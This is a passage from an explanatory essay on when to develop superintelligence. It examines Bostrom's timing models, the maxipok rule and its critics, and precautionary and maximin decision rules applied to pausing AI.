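| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

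In all eight cases, the launch would still carry a 15% to 25% risk of killing everyone.

### Moving fast and pausing late

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers build the dangerous system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself instead of weaker predecessors. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year or less after that. This nearly halves the risk over the first 1.3 years. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%.

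If such a system would otherwise take ten years to build but could be available sooner, the best choice in the model is to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, again for starting risks of 20% and 50%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Amodei's case against the 2023 pause relied on a similar idea. Nobody has measured the rates of progress in Bostrom's scenarios, so how much a late pause would achieve is still a guess.

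In another version of the model, developers use the pause to test how dangerous the system is, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it fails. Testing always helps on average, but it doesn't always make developers more cautious. In one scenario it lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

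### The old, the young and the worst off

No single launch date is best for everyone. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula for t* implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. A launch after four months would suit the older person but expose the younger one to a 48% risk of death.

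Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors launching advanced AI earlier, because old and sick people can't wait long and poor people have less to lose. He acknowledges that poor countries have younger populations, but thinks poor people still have fewer years left on average.

The argument depends on who counts as worst off. If the worst off are the people with the fewest years left, the old get priority. But someone might think that it matters most to reach about 70, and that life beyond that adds little. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", the young are worse off because they haven't yet had a full life, and the best launch date is much later.

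Bostrom rejects the full cup view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remedy. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but the researchers did not ask whether the young should risk death to extend them.

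The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent, and says in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the tradeoffs. That answers Kulveit's point about analysis, but surgery requires only one patient's consent, while billions of people would have to live with a choice that others made about superintelligence.

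### Longer lives without superintelligence

Medical progress could make waiting much safer for people now alive. Bostrom considers a case where the yearly risk of death falls to 0.07% as soon as the dangerous system exists, before anyone deploys it. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the best pause starting from a 50% risk becomes 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if people discount the future at only 1.5% a year. He adds that expecting such progress could be enough to justify waiting. If people were confident that medicine would slow aging by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal.

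But Bostrom does not estimate how likely this is. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered that a glaring omission, given how carefully he models safety research. Bostrom replied that research on aging has made slow progress so far, but he gave no numbers. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that this is another reason to pause late. Another commenter proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks current methods have a decent chance of working but notes that hardly anyone uses them.

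The commenter's complaint is fair. If weaker AI systems could provide much of the medical benefit, people could delay launching a more powerful system for years, just as the heart patient could put off his operation if he had a drug that let him wait. The case for an early launch depends on weaker systems not providing that benefit soon.

### Children, descendants and the end of humanity

Kulveit mainly objected that people want more than many good years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential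 risk.

The last of these replies is the weakest. A living person's wish for humanity to continue is arguably one of their interests, so even a view that counts only existing people could include it. Leaving it out makes extinction look no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to ignoring future generations. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He replied to Habryka that it is worth working out the implications of positions that philosophers take seriously, and that governments act more as if they serve current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed but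 said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even modest concern for future people would greatly change the results. One commenter calculated how long people would wait before launch if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Average life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every optimal wait in Bostrom's first table of launch times grows by at least four years.

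Another commenter compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of humanity, where any survivors in either case would live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model, like Jones's, treats the two as equal. The commenter argued that most people would find the second horrifying, yet it is better than the first for anyone who cares about humanity's future, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the second case also leaves people with very unequal fates. Neither point explains why the loss of all future generations should be given no weight.

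### What Bostrom concludes and how others may read him

In the same exchange, Bostrom said it could be "highly misleading" to describe a 97% risk as acceptable, because the simple model shows only that launching at a lower risk would raise life expectancy under its assumptions, and it ignores many things that matter. This description of the model is reasonable, but his paper is easy to misread because the table containing the 97% figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

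Bostrom restricts the analysis to existing people and to what he calls mundane considerations, leaving out questions such as whether we live in a simulation. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by coming too early, moving the work to less careful developers, or becoming permanent. He is more favorable to a leading developer pausing to use its lead for extra safety work, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

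Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He also thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Above all, he fears that policymakers will take the paper literally, and he counts Amodei as a policymaker because of Amodei's power over AI development.

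Kulveit likewise expected people to cite *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) as vague support for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The paper soon reached readers outside the field when the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted its abstract in February 2026. The abstract mentions a "person-affecting stance", but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss that the results give no weight to future generations. By the autumn Amodei was publicly arguing for slower development, so Häggström's fear about him has not come true so far.

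## Maxipok: putting the avoidance of existential catastrophe first

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion more than twenty years before his 2026 analysis, when he took into account everyone who might ever live.

Bostrom (2003) began *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people who live for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10^13 potential lives. If people could also live as computer simulations, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second.

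This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. But a delay loses only a small part of the future, and an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Suppose humanity would have T years to use these resources, with a probability S of surviving to do so. A policy raises that probability by Δ but delays everything by D years. If every year is equally valuable, the policy is worthwhile when

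(S + Δ) × (T − D) > S × T, or D < Δ × T / (S + Δ).

Galaxies last billions of years. If T is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the policy is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, because S + Δ can't be more than 1. This matches Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years". For a ten-year delay, the break-even risk reduction is at most one-millionth of a percentage point.

Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should simply minimize existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he restated this as a rule called maxipok: when pursuing the impartial good, maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. "Impartial" limits the rule to choices made for everyone's benefit, so a person can follow it when setting policy and still put their own children first at home.

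The argument depends on counting additional happy lives as a benefit and distant lives as about as important as present ones. Bostrom says it still holds with some discounting of the future, but a constant rate quickly undermines it. At 1% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only 100 years of the present, so a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million. Jones's results also changed greatly with the discount rate.

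### What the rule implies for AI

Maxipok gives no independent weight to economic growth or medical cures. If a delay lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe even slightly, its economic cost is irrelevant. The rule doesn't always favor delay, though, because people who follow it have to count every existential risk, including any that AI could remove. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics, for example, pose a background risk of catastrophe even if nobody builds advanced AI.

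Suppose waiting ten years to build AI would cut the risk that it causes an existential catastrophe from 5% to 1%. Suppose also that the risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, and that a successful AI would eliminate it. If humanity waits, it has about a 99% chance of getting through the ten years and then a 99% chance of surviving the launch, so the total risk is about 2%, which is lower than the 5% risk of building AI now.

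| Plan | Risk from AI | Background risk before launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 5% | none | 5% |
| Wait ten years | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Wait twenty years, with AI risk falling only to 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Wait ten years, with background risk of 0.5% a year | 1% | 4.9% | 5.8% |

In this example, the second decade of waiting adds more background risk than it takes away in AI risk, so humanity should build AI after ten years. If background risk were above about 0.41% a year, building now would be better than waiting ten years. Background risk counts against waiting only to the extent that AI would reduce it. If nuclear war would be just as likely after AI is built as before, those ten years are equally dangerous under either plan, and only the fall in AI risk from 5% to 1% matters.

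These waits can be far longer than those that are best for people now alive. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula behind Bostrom's 2026 results gives a wait of about eight months when it uses a 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies, and about 29 years when it uses a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity ends.

A delay might also never end. A forum post, *longtermists should worry about ai not being developed*, argues that a pause raises the chance of stagnation. (Longtermists give great weight to how today's decisions affect the distant future.) If humanity never developed the technology it needs to reach its potential, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. In the example, a ten-year wait is no longer worthwhile if the chance of it becoming permanent exceeds about 3%.

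Maxipok therefore leaves much of the policy dispute open. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a critique by two philosophers, complained that the rule is of little use when nobody knows whether slowing AI or pressing ahead would lower the risk. The complaint is fair about how much the rule can decide. Elena and Farid disagreed about whether less careful developers would overtake the others during a delay, so they could both follow maxipok and still disagree about the delay.

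### Faster growth and the time spent in danger

The example treats background risk as fixed, but it may depend on the level of technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the case where each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk then depends on how dangerous each level is and how long humanity stays there. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% yearly risk before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is 4.9%.

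Faster progress can therefore make the next few years more dangerous and still improve the chance of long-term survival. Stopping progress would leave the yearly risk above zero forever, which would make an eventual catastrophe certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect technology to become safer because richer societies spend more on safety, as in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model. In their version, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls as society gives up more consumption to reduce it. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. In a simulation with a gamma of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

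These results apply to dangers that come from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, but much of the danger from AI may come from building it. Doubling the speed of development halves the time each step takes, so the total risk falls only if the yearly risk less than doubles. In Jones's model of AI, the yearly risk exactly doubles, so speed doesn't change the total. If haste leads developers to skip tests, the yearly risk could more than double, and faster development would then be more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good enough policy can sometimes make faster development safer even in this case, but they don't claim to have studied this kind of risk thoroughly.

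Their main results also assume that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. People who want to slow AI fear something similar, because they doubt that alignment research can keep up.

Commenters raised related doubts about Aschenbrenner's earlier work. One, quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, noted that fear of being conquered can drive a country to develop dangerous technology however rich it is. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, thought the argument probably fails if the peak in AI risk is high enough. This objection works if people can use the time before the peak to lower it. A high peak alone does not refute the argument, because passing any peak faster means less time in danger.

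Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of a later version that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping technological development in general, but a much weaker one against slowing AI in particular. In the 2024 version, they explicitly do not oppose regulating risky technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation by rich societies.

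### Survival in a worse world

Maxipok treats every future without an existential catastrophe as equally acceptable. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, the critique that Forethought summarized, argue that this can lead people to make the future worse. Let Pb and Px be the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with some action, and let Kb and Kx be the expected value of the future in each case if humanity does avoid it. The action's total effect is

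(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the action's trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if catastrophe is avoided.

In their example, small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If the future without it is worth 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good, yet anyone who follows maxipok should support it.

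The result depends on the size of the risk. If the government removed a risk of more than 5%, it would be worth having despite this loss. An international AI authority that made the future 5% worse but cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2% would raise expected value from 0.90 to about 0.93. The critique therefore matters most to people who think the risk from AI is small. Someone who puts it at 0.4% has more reason to worry about what kind of permanent authority might prevent a catastrophe.

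Maxipok would rarely go wrong if nearly every likely future had a value close to either zero or some very high level. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would move toward the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out.

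Dichotomy could also hold if value had an upper limit that most decent futures would nearly reach. But there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, so futures could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were a thousand times better than ordinary uses, because any future without it would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best use is that much better, but they point out that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If the groups that use resources best control 30% of all resources, the future could have about 30% of its possible value, and small changes in that share would matter a great deal.

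MacAskill and Assadi doubt that only existential catastrophes have permanent effects, which is a possible defence of maxipok. They think it is at least as likely as extinction that some values, institutions or distribution of power will become permanent this century. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they can make exact copies of themselves and check them against the original. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people to work on questions such as who controls advanced AI and what rights digital minds should have, as well as on preventing catastrophe.

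Some readers thought this attacked a stronger claim than Bostrom had made. He had written that maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and a rule of thumb can be worth following despite a counterexample if it works better than the alternatives. This defense is reasonable, since "improve whatever becomes permanent" is much harder to apply, but it is weak in cases like the world government, where maxipok clearly leaves out something important.

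One reader defended a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most permanent arrangements that miss the best futures would lose more than 90% of the possible value and so would already count as existential catastrophes. This defends maxipok but makes it harder to agree on, because many people would be content with a stable, pleasant world that never spreads beyond Earth and would be surprised to hear it called a catastrophe.

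Another reader argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Governments may therefore do better to cooperate on survival even if MacAskill and Assadi are right that survival isn't all that matters.

### How long the future would last

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts that more happy lives are better but argues that Bostrom and others greatly overestimate how many more there would be if we reduced existential risk today. Bostrom (2013) imagined one billion people living on Earth for a billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of 100 years each. Cutting existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would then save 10^8 lives in expectation.

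Thorstad objects that this reduction is in the total risk over a billion years, and people today can do little about the risk in most of those years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to average less than two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. A reduction that sounds tiny would therefore require every later generation to be extraordinarily safe.

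He also objects that such estimates ignore background risk. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to last only about five centuries. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then adds 1% of five centuries, or five years. On these assumptions, a ten-year delay of AI's benefits would have to lower the risk by roughly two percentage points to break even, instead of a millionth of one.

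Thorstad shows how much this matters using an existing estimate for a $250 billion program that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favorable case, the original estimate was about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. If the program lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

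The usual answer to both objections is that the present danger is temporary. If existential risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 centuries, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point adds about 10,000 expected years instead of five. People who think a well-controlled superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers have a reason to expect such a fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a different reason, which is that rich societies are increasingly willing to pay for safety. Thorstad considers the idea of a temporary danger a striking claim that others have given reasons to doubt.

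Oddly, this means that people who think existential risk is high have a weaker case for maxipok than people who think it is low, unless they also expect the risk to fall sharply. Bengio or Hubinger could still worry about AI, but to argue that the stakes are astronomical, they would need a view about the centuries after AI as well as the next ten years.

### How many people would live in it

Finally, Thorstad objects that Bostrom counts how many people the world could hold, not how many are likely to be born. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, one projection gives at most 20 to 30 billion future births, even without a catastrophe.

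With 30 billion future lives, a one-percentage-point fall in extinction risk still saves 300 million lives in expectation, which is a large benefit but not enough to make every other concern negligible. If each life lasts a century, those 300 million lives add up to 30 billion years. A ten-year delay in AI's benefits would affect about 80 billion years of life among the eight billion people now alive, so it would cancel the gain if it made those years roughly two-fifths worse.

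Groups with high birth rates might reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the highest-fertility groups, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. He takes digital minds more seriously, because people could program them to expand. Bostrom's largest estimates already depend on such minds. But if most of the future population will be digital, a follower of maxipok may have to put the safety of digital minds ahead of the welfare of future humans. Most people don't mean this when they say they want humanity to survive.

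Settling space would also increase the population, though perhaps more slowly than longtermists assume. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on existential safety does more good than spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumed instead that settlers would spend a thousand years building up each planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

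### Tiny chances of vast futures

Multiplying the value of an enormous possible future by a tiny probability can lead to conclusions that few people accept, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom considered a future of 10^52 lives and gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being correct. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth as much as saving 10^20 lives.

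A reader who reworked the calculation in *help me understand this expected value calculation* could not reproduce its result. The inputs give 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives, ten billion times the stated figure. The error doesn't affect the argument, because either number is vastly larger than the eight billion people now alive. By the same arithmetic, a project with a 10^−20 chance of preventing extinction would be better than one certain to save everyone alive today. But nobody could tell such a chance apart from zero, or from an equally small chance that the project would cause extinction.

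A ceiling on value would prevent this, since no future could then be good enough to make up for an arbitrarily small probability. But MacAskill and Assadi argue that if goodness is capped but badness is not, even a minuscule chance of a future full of suffering could make human survival bad on balance. Someone who adopted the ceiling to avoid fanaticism could therefore end up favoring extinction.

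Supporters of slowing AI answer more simply that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In the example of a ten-year wait, the total risk falls by 3 percentage points. If a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, that is 30 times the 0.1-point reduction needed to break even. A government could reach the same decision as a follower of maxipok without counting anyone born more than a few generations from now.

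## Precaution: deciding when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Maxipok and the calculations by Jones and Bostrom all start from a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan, Kapoor and Shendruk think nobody has a probability good enough to use. If they are right, governments still need a rule for deciding what AI companies may build, but it has to work without a probability. Most candidates are versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for protection against serious harm before anyone has established how likely it is.

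In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign a probability to each outcome, from uncertainty, where they know the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein notes that some people see the danger of extinction from AI as uncertain in this sense.

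Treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on how someone lists them. If the list is "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone", the chance of extinction is 50%. Splitting the second outcome into "AI makes people rich" and "AI changes little" lowers the chance to a third, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

### Weak, strong and catastrophe-specific versions

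The best-known weak version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A much stronger version came from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe.

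Applied to AI, the Rio version rules out only the argument that governments can wait because nobody has proved that AI could kill everyone. It leaves open whether they should test models, delay them or ban them. Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial, since everyone already accepts that proof isn't necessary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that opponents of regulation have often relied on the lack of proof, and cites asbestos, where proof came too late to prevent severe damage. The Wingspread version is too demanding. A chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice threatens health, so its maker would also have to prove it safe.

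Other versions fall between these two and apply only to catastrophes. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposed one with eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about the threat, and which precautions are appropriate. The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a blunter rule, which excludes any option with a nonzero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Bengio's statement that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable works in the same way. But if every option carries some chance of extinction, this rule excludes them all.

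*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for flatly refusing to take a risk of extinction, because anyone who accepts one such risk will be persuaded to accept others. If humanity took a 5% risk of extinction 50 times, it would have about an 8% chance of surviving them all. The essay makes exceptions for an AI that would lower the total risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction.

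The arithmetic is right, but it only shows that humanity can't keep taking risks of the same size. If the first risk were 5% and each later risk were half as large as the one before, the total would never exceed 10%. A commenter on the essay made the related point that AI developers don't see success as surviving just one risk in a series, because they expect a safe superintelligence to prevent later dangers.

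### Maximin and minimax regret

Two rules from decision theory make precaution more exact. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best that any option would have produced in the same circumstances.

Bostrom's comparison of launching superintelligence now with never launching it shows how much the two rules can differ. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, 1,400 years if a launch succeeds and none if it fails.

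| Option | AI is safe | AI kills everyone | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,400 years | 0 years | 0 years | 40 years |
| Never build | 40 years | 40 years | 40 years | 1,360 years |

Someone who follows maximin never builds, because 40 years is better than none. Someone who follows minimax regret builds, because they could lose at most 40 years by building but might miss 1,360 by abstaining.

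The second result depends on ignoring future generations. It reverses if losing humanity's future is worse than losing about 1,320 years of life for each person now alive. The 30 billion future births in Thorstad's low projection would come to about 375 years for each living person, so minimax regret would still favor building. On Bostrom's assumption of a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, the figure is 125 million years, and the rule favors abstaining.

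Maximin avoids this calculation because it requires only ranking the outcomes from best to worst. Supporters of minimax regret think their rule suits precaution better than maximin does because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replied that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and that following minimax regret sometimes requires risking it.

### When maximin is reasonable

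Maximin is too cautious to be a general rule. Someone who followed it would give up a large and nearly certain gain to make a very unlikely worst case slightly better. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued for using it only under certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls. In his example, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, it makes sense to choose the second option and give up the chance of an extra $50.

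Gardiner's conditions are that the probabilities are unreliable, people care little about what they give up by being cautious, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threat is realistic. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Most people could accept that the probabilities are unreliable, since published estimates differ widely. But a rough range of estimates is sometimes enough to make a decision, and then maximin isn't needed.

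Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but using maximin also requires that caution guarantee an acceptable outcome. Whether it does depends on a person's situation. A patient with a few months to live, unlike a healthy 30-year-old, can't expect a decent life without superintelligence, so she has little to protect by following maximin.

Hopster writes that scholars of precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, not a far-fetched one. The 2023 survey's median estimate of 5% suggests that AI researchers generally think catastrophe is realistic, though LeCun would disagree. Maximin therefore still requires some of the probability judgments it was meant to replace, because calling a scenario far-fetched means that its probability is very low.

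The condition that we give up little by being cautious is the hardest to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The money may matter less than it seems, because in Jones's model with a gamma of 2, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better for the average American. The health gains are much harder to dismiss, because a superintelligence might save many lives.

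The benefits lost through caution also depend on the policy. A two-year delay sacrifices far less than a permanent ban, so Gardiner's conditions support a delay much better than a ban. Even a delay may not meet those conditions for someone who expects AI to cure aging soon.

Sunstein also objects that the argument risks being trivial, because people who can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing don't need a special rule to do so. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he calls maximin generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favor eliminating such outcomes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, citing the variety of precautions in navigation systems.

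### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they are paralyzing (*Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, 2003). He argued that regulation and inaction both create risks to health, safety or the environment, so a principle that forbids any step that might do serious harm forbids every step, including doing nothing.

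AI is a good example if a rival might build the same system. The next table reuses Bostrom's figures, on the assumption that the system is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

| Option | Safe, no rival | Unsafe, no rival | Safe, rival builds | Unsafe, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 1,400 years | 0 years | 1,400 years | 0 years |
| Abstain | 40 years | 40 years | 1,400 years | 0 years |

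The worst outcome is now that everyone dies, whether we build or abstain, so maximin can't choose between the two. Decision theorists sometimes break such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. If they count every column, the next-worst outcome is 0 years for building and 40 for abstaining, which favors abstaining. If they count each different outcome only once, the figure for building rises to 1,400 years while abstaining stays at 40, which favors building.

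Minimax regret gives the same answer as before, because the choice makes no difference when the rival builds anyway. Even without a rival, maximin may not favor abstaining, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might cause extinction in a world without advanced AI. If those threats are realistic, the worst outcome of abstaining is still extinction.

Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. Someone with these habits would pay more attention to a new AI system than to the diseases it might cure. People who favor building AI can be just as selective, counting everything a pause could put at risk but leaving out the harm the system itself could do.

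### Proportionality

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumes that any risk triggers it and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and in many historical cases the dangers were far from equal. Regulating asbestos earlier might have wasted money, but people died because it was left unregulated.

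This answers Sunstein well for asbestos, but less well for AI, where both building a system and holding back may risk extinction. Whether the two dangers are unequal depends on how likely a rival is to build the system and how careful the rival would be, so people who want precaution without probabilities would still have to estimate both.

The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a version of the principle that addresses this problem. It requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the same principle must not also forbid it. Among consistent precautions, people should choose the one that sacrifices the least. Suppose a country stops building advanced AI because the AI could plausibly cause extinction. If withdrawing could just as plausibly cause extinction, by leaving the field to a reckless rival, then Steel's test rules out stopping alone. An agreement that also binds the rival might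 pass.

An agreement could have dangers of its own, and Bostrom lists several. Computer hardware might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. Steel's test requires anyone who proposes a pause to judge these dangers by the same standard of evidence as the danger from AI.

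### Waiting in order to learn

Precaution can also make sense for people who trust their probabilities, if a mistake would be irreversible and they expect to learn more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. It is worth 100 if it is safe and does harm of 300 if it isn't. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, which is better than never adopting it. But suppose that waiting a year would show whether it is safe, and would reduce its value if safe to 95. People who wait can reject it if it is dangerous, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 95 = 76.

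If people could undo the damage at a total loss of 10 instead of 300, adopting it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. That is slightly more than waiting, so they should adopt it now and fix any problems later. The case for waiting therefore depends on the damage being irreversible, as extinction would be.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied this tradeoff for a technology that spreads through many sectors of the economy while society learns about its risks. They found that the best path of adoption is gradual and usually speeds up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. Jones summarizes the result as a case for delay when the costs are somewhat irreversible, and Gans (2024) describes it as a precautionary motive.

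Companies left to themselves won't follow the best path if other people bear some of the damage. A policy that treats every sector alike helps but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favor both taxing machine learning and restricting its use in particular sectors.

The model covers misuse of AI across an economy, so it applies only partly to extinction. A government can allow AI in advertising before hospitals, but it may not be possible to adopt a superintelligence a few sectors at a time. The case for waiting also depends on people learning something useful in the meantime, which Amodei thought unlikely in 2023 but likely by 2026.

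### Who has to prove what

Precaution often reverses the burden of proof. A company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, instead of being free to sell it until a regulator shows that it is dangerous. Defenders of this approach mean proof to some set standard, though critics sometimes take them to mean absolute proof, which no technology could provide. Reversing the burden also changes what people find out, because companies have a reason not to look for dangers if their products are legal until someone proves them dangerous.

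The reversal has drawbacks too. Gans cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of product liability. Companies might otherwise have developed implants that helped patients, and nobody can count the people who would have benefited.

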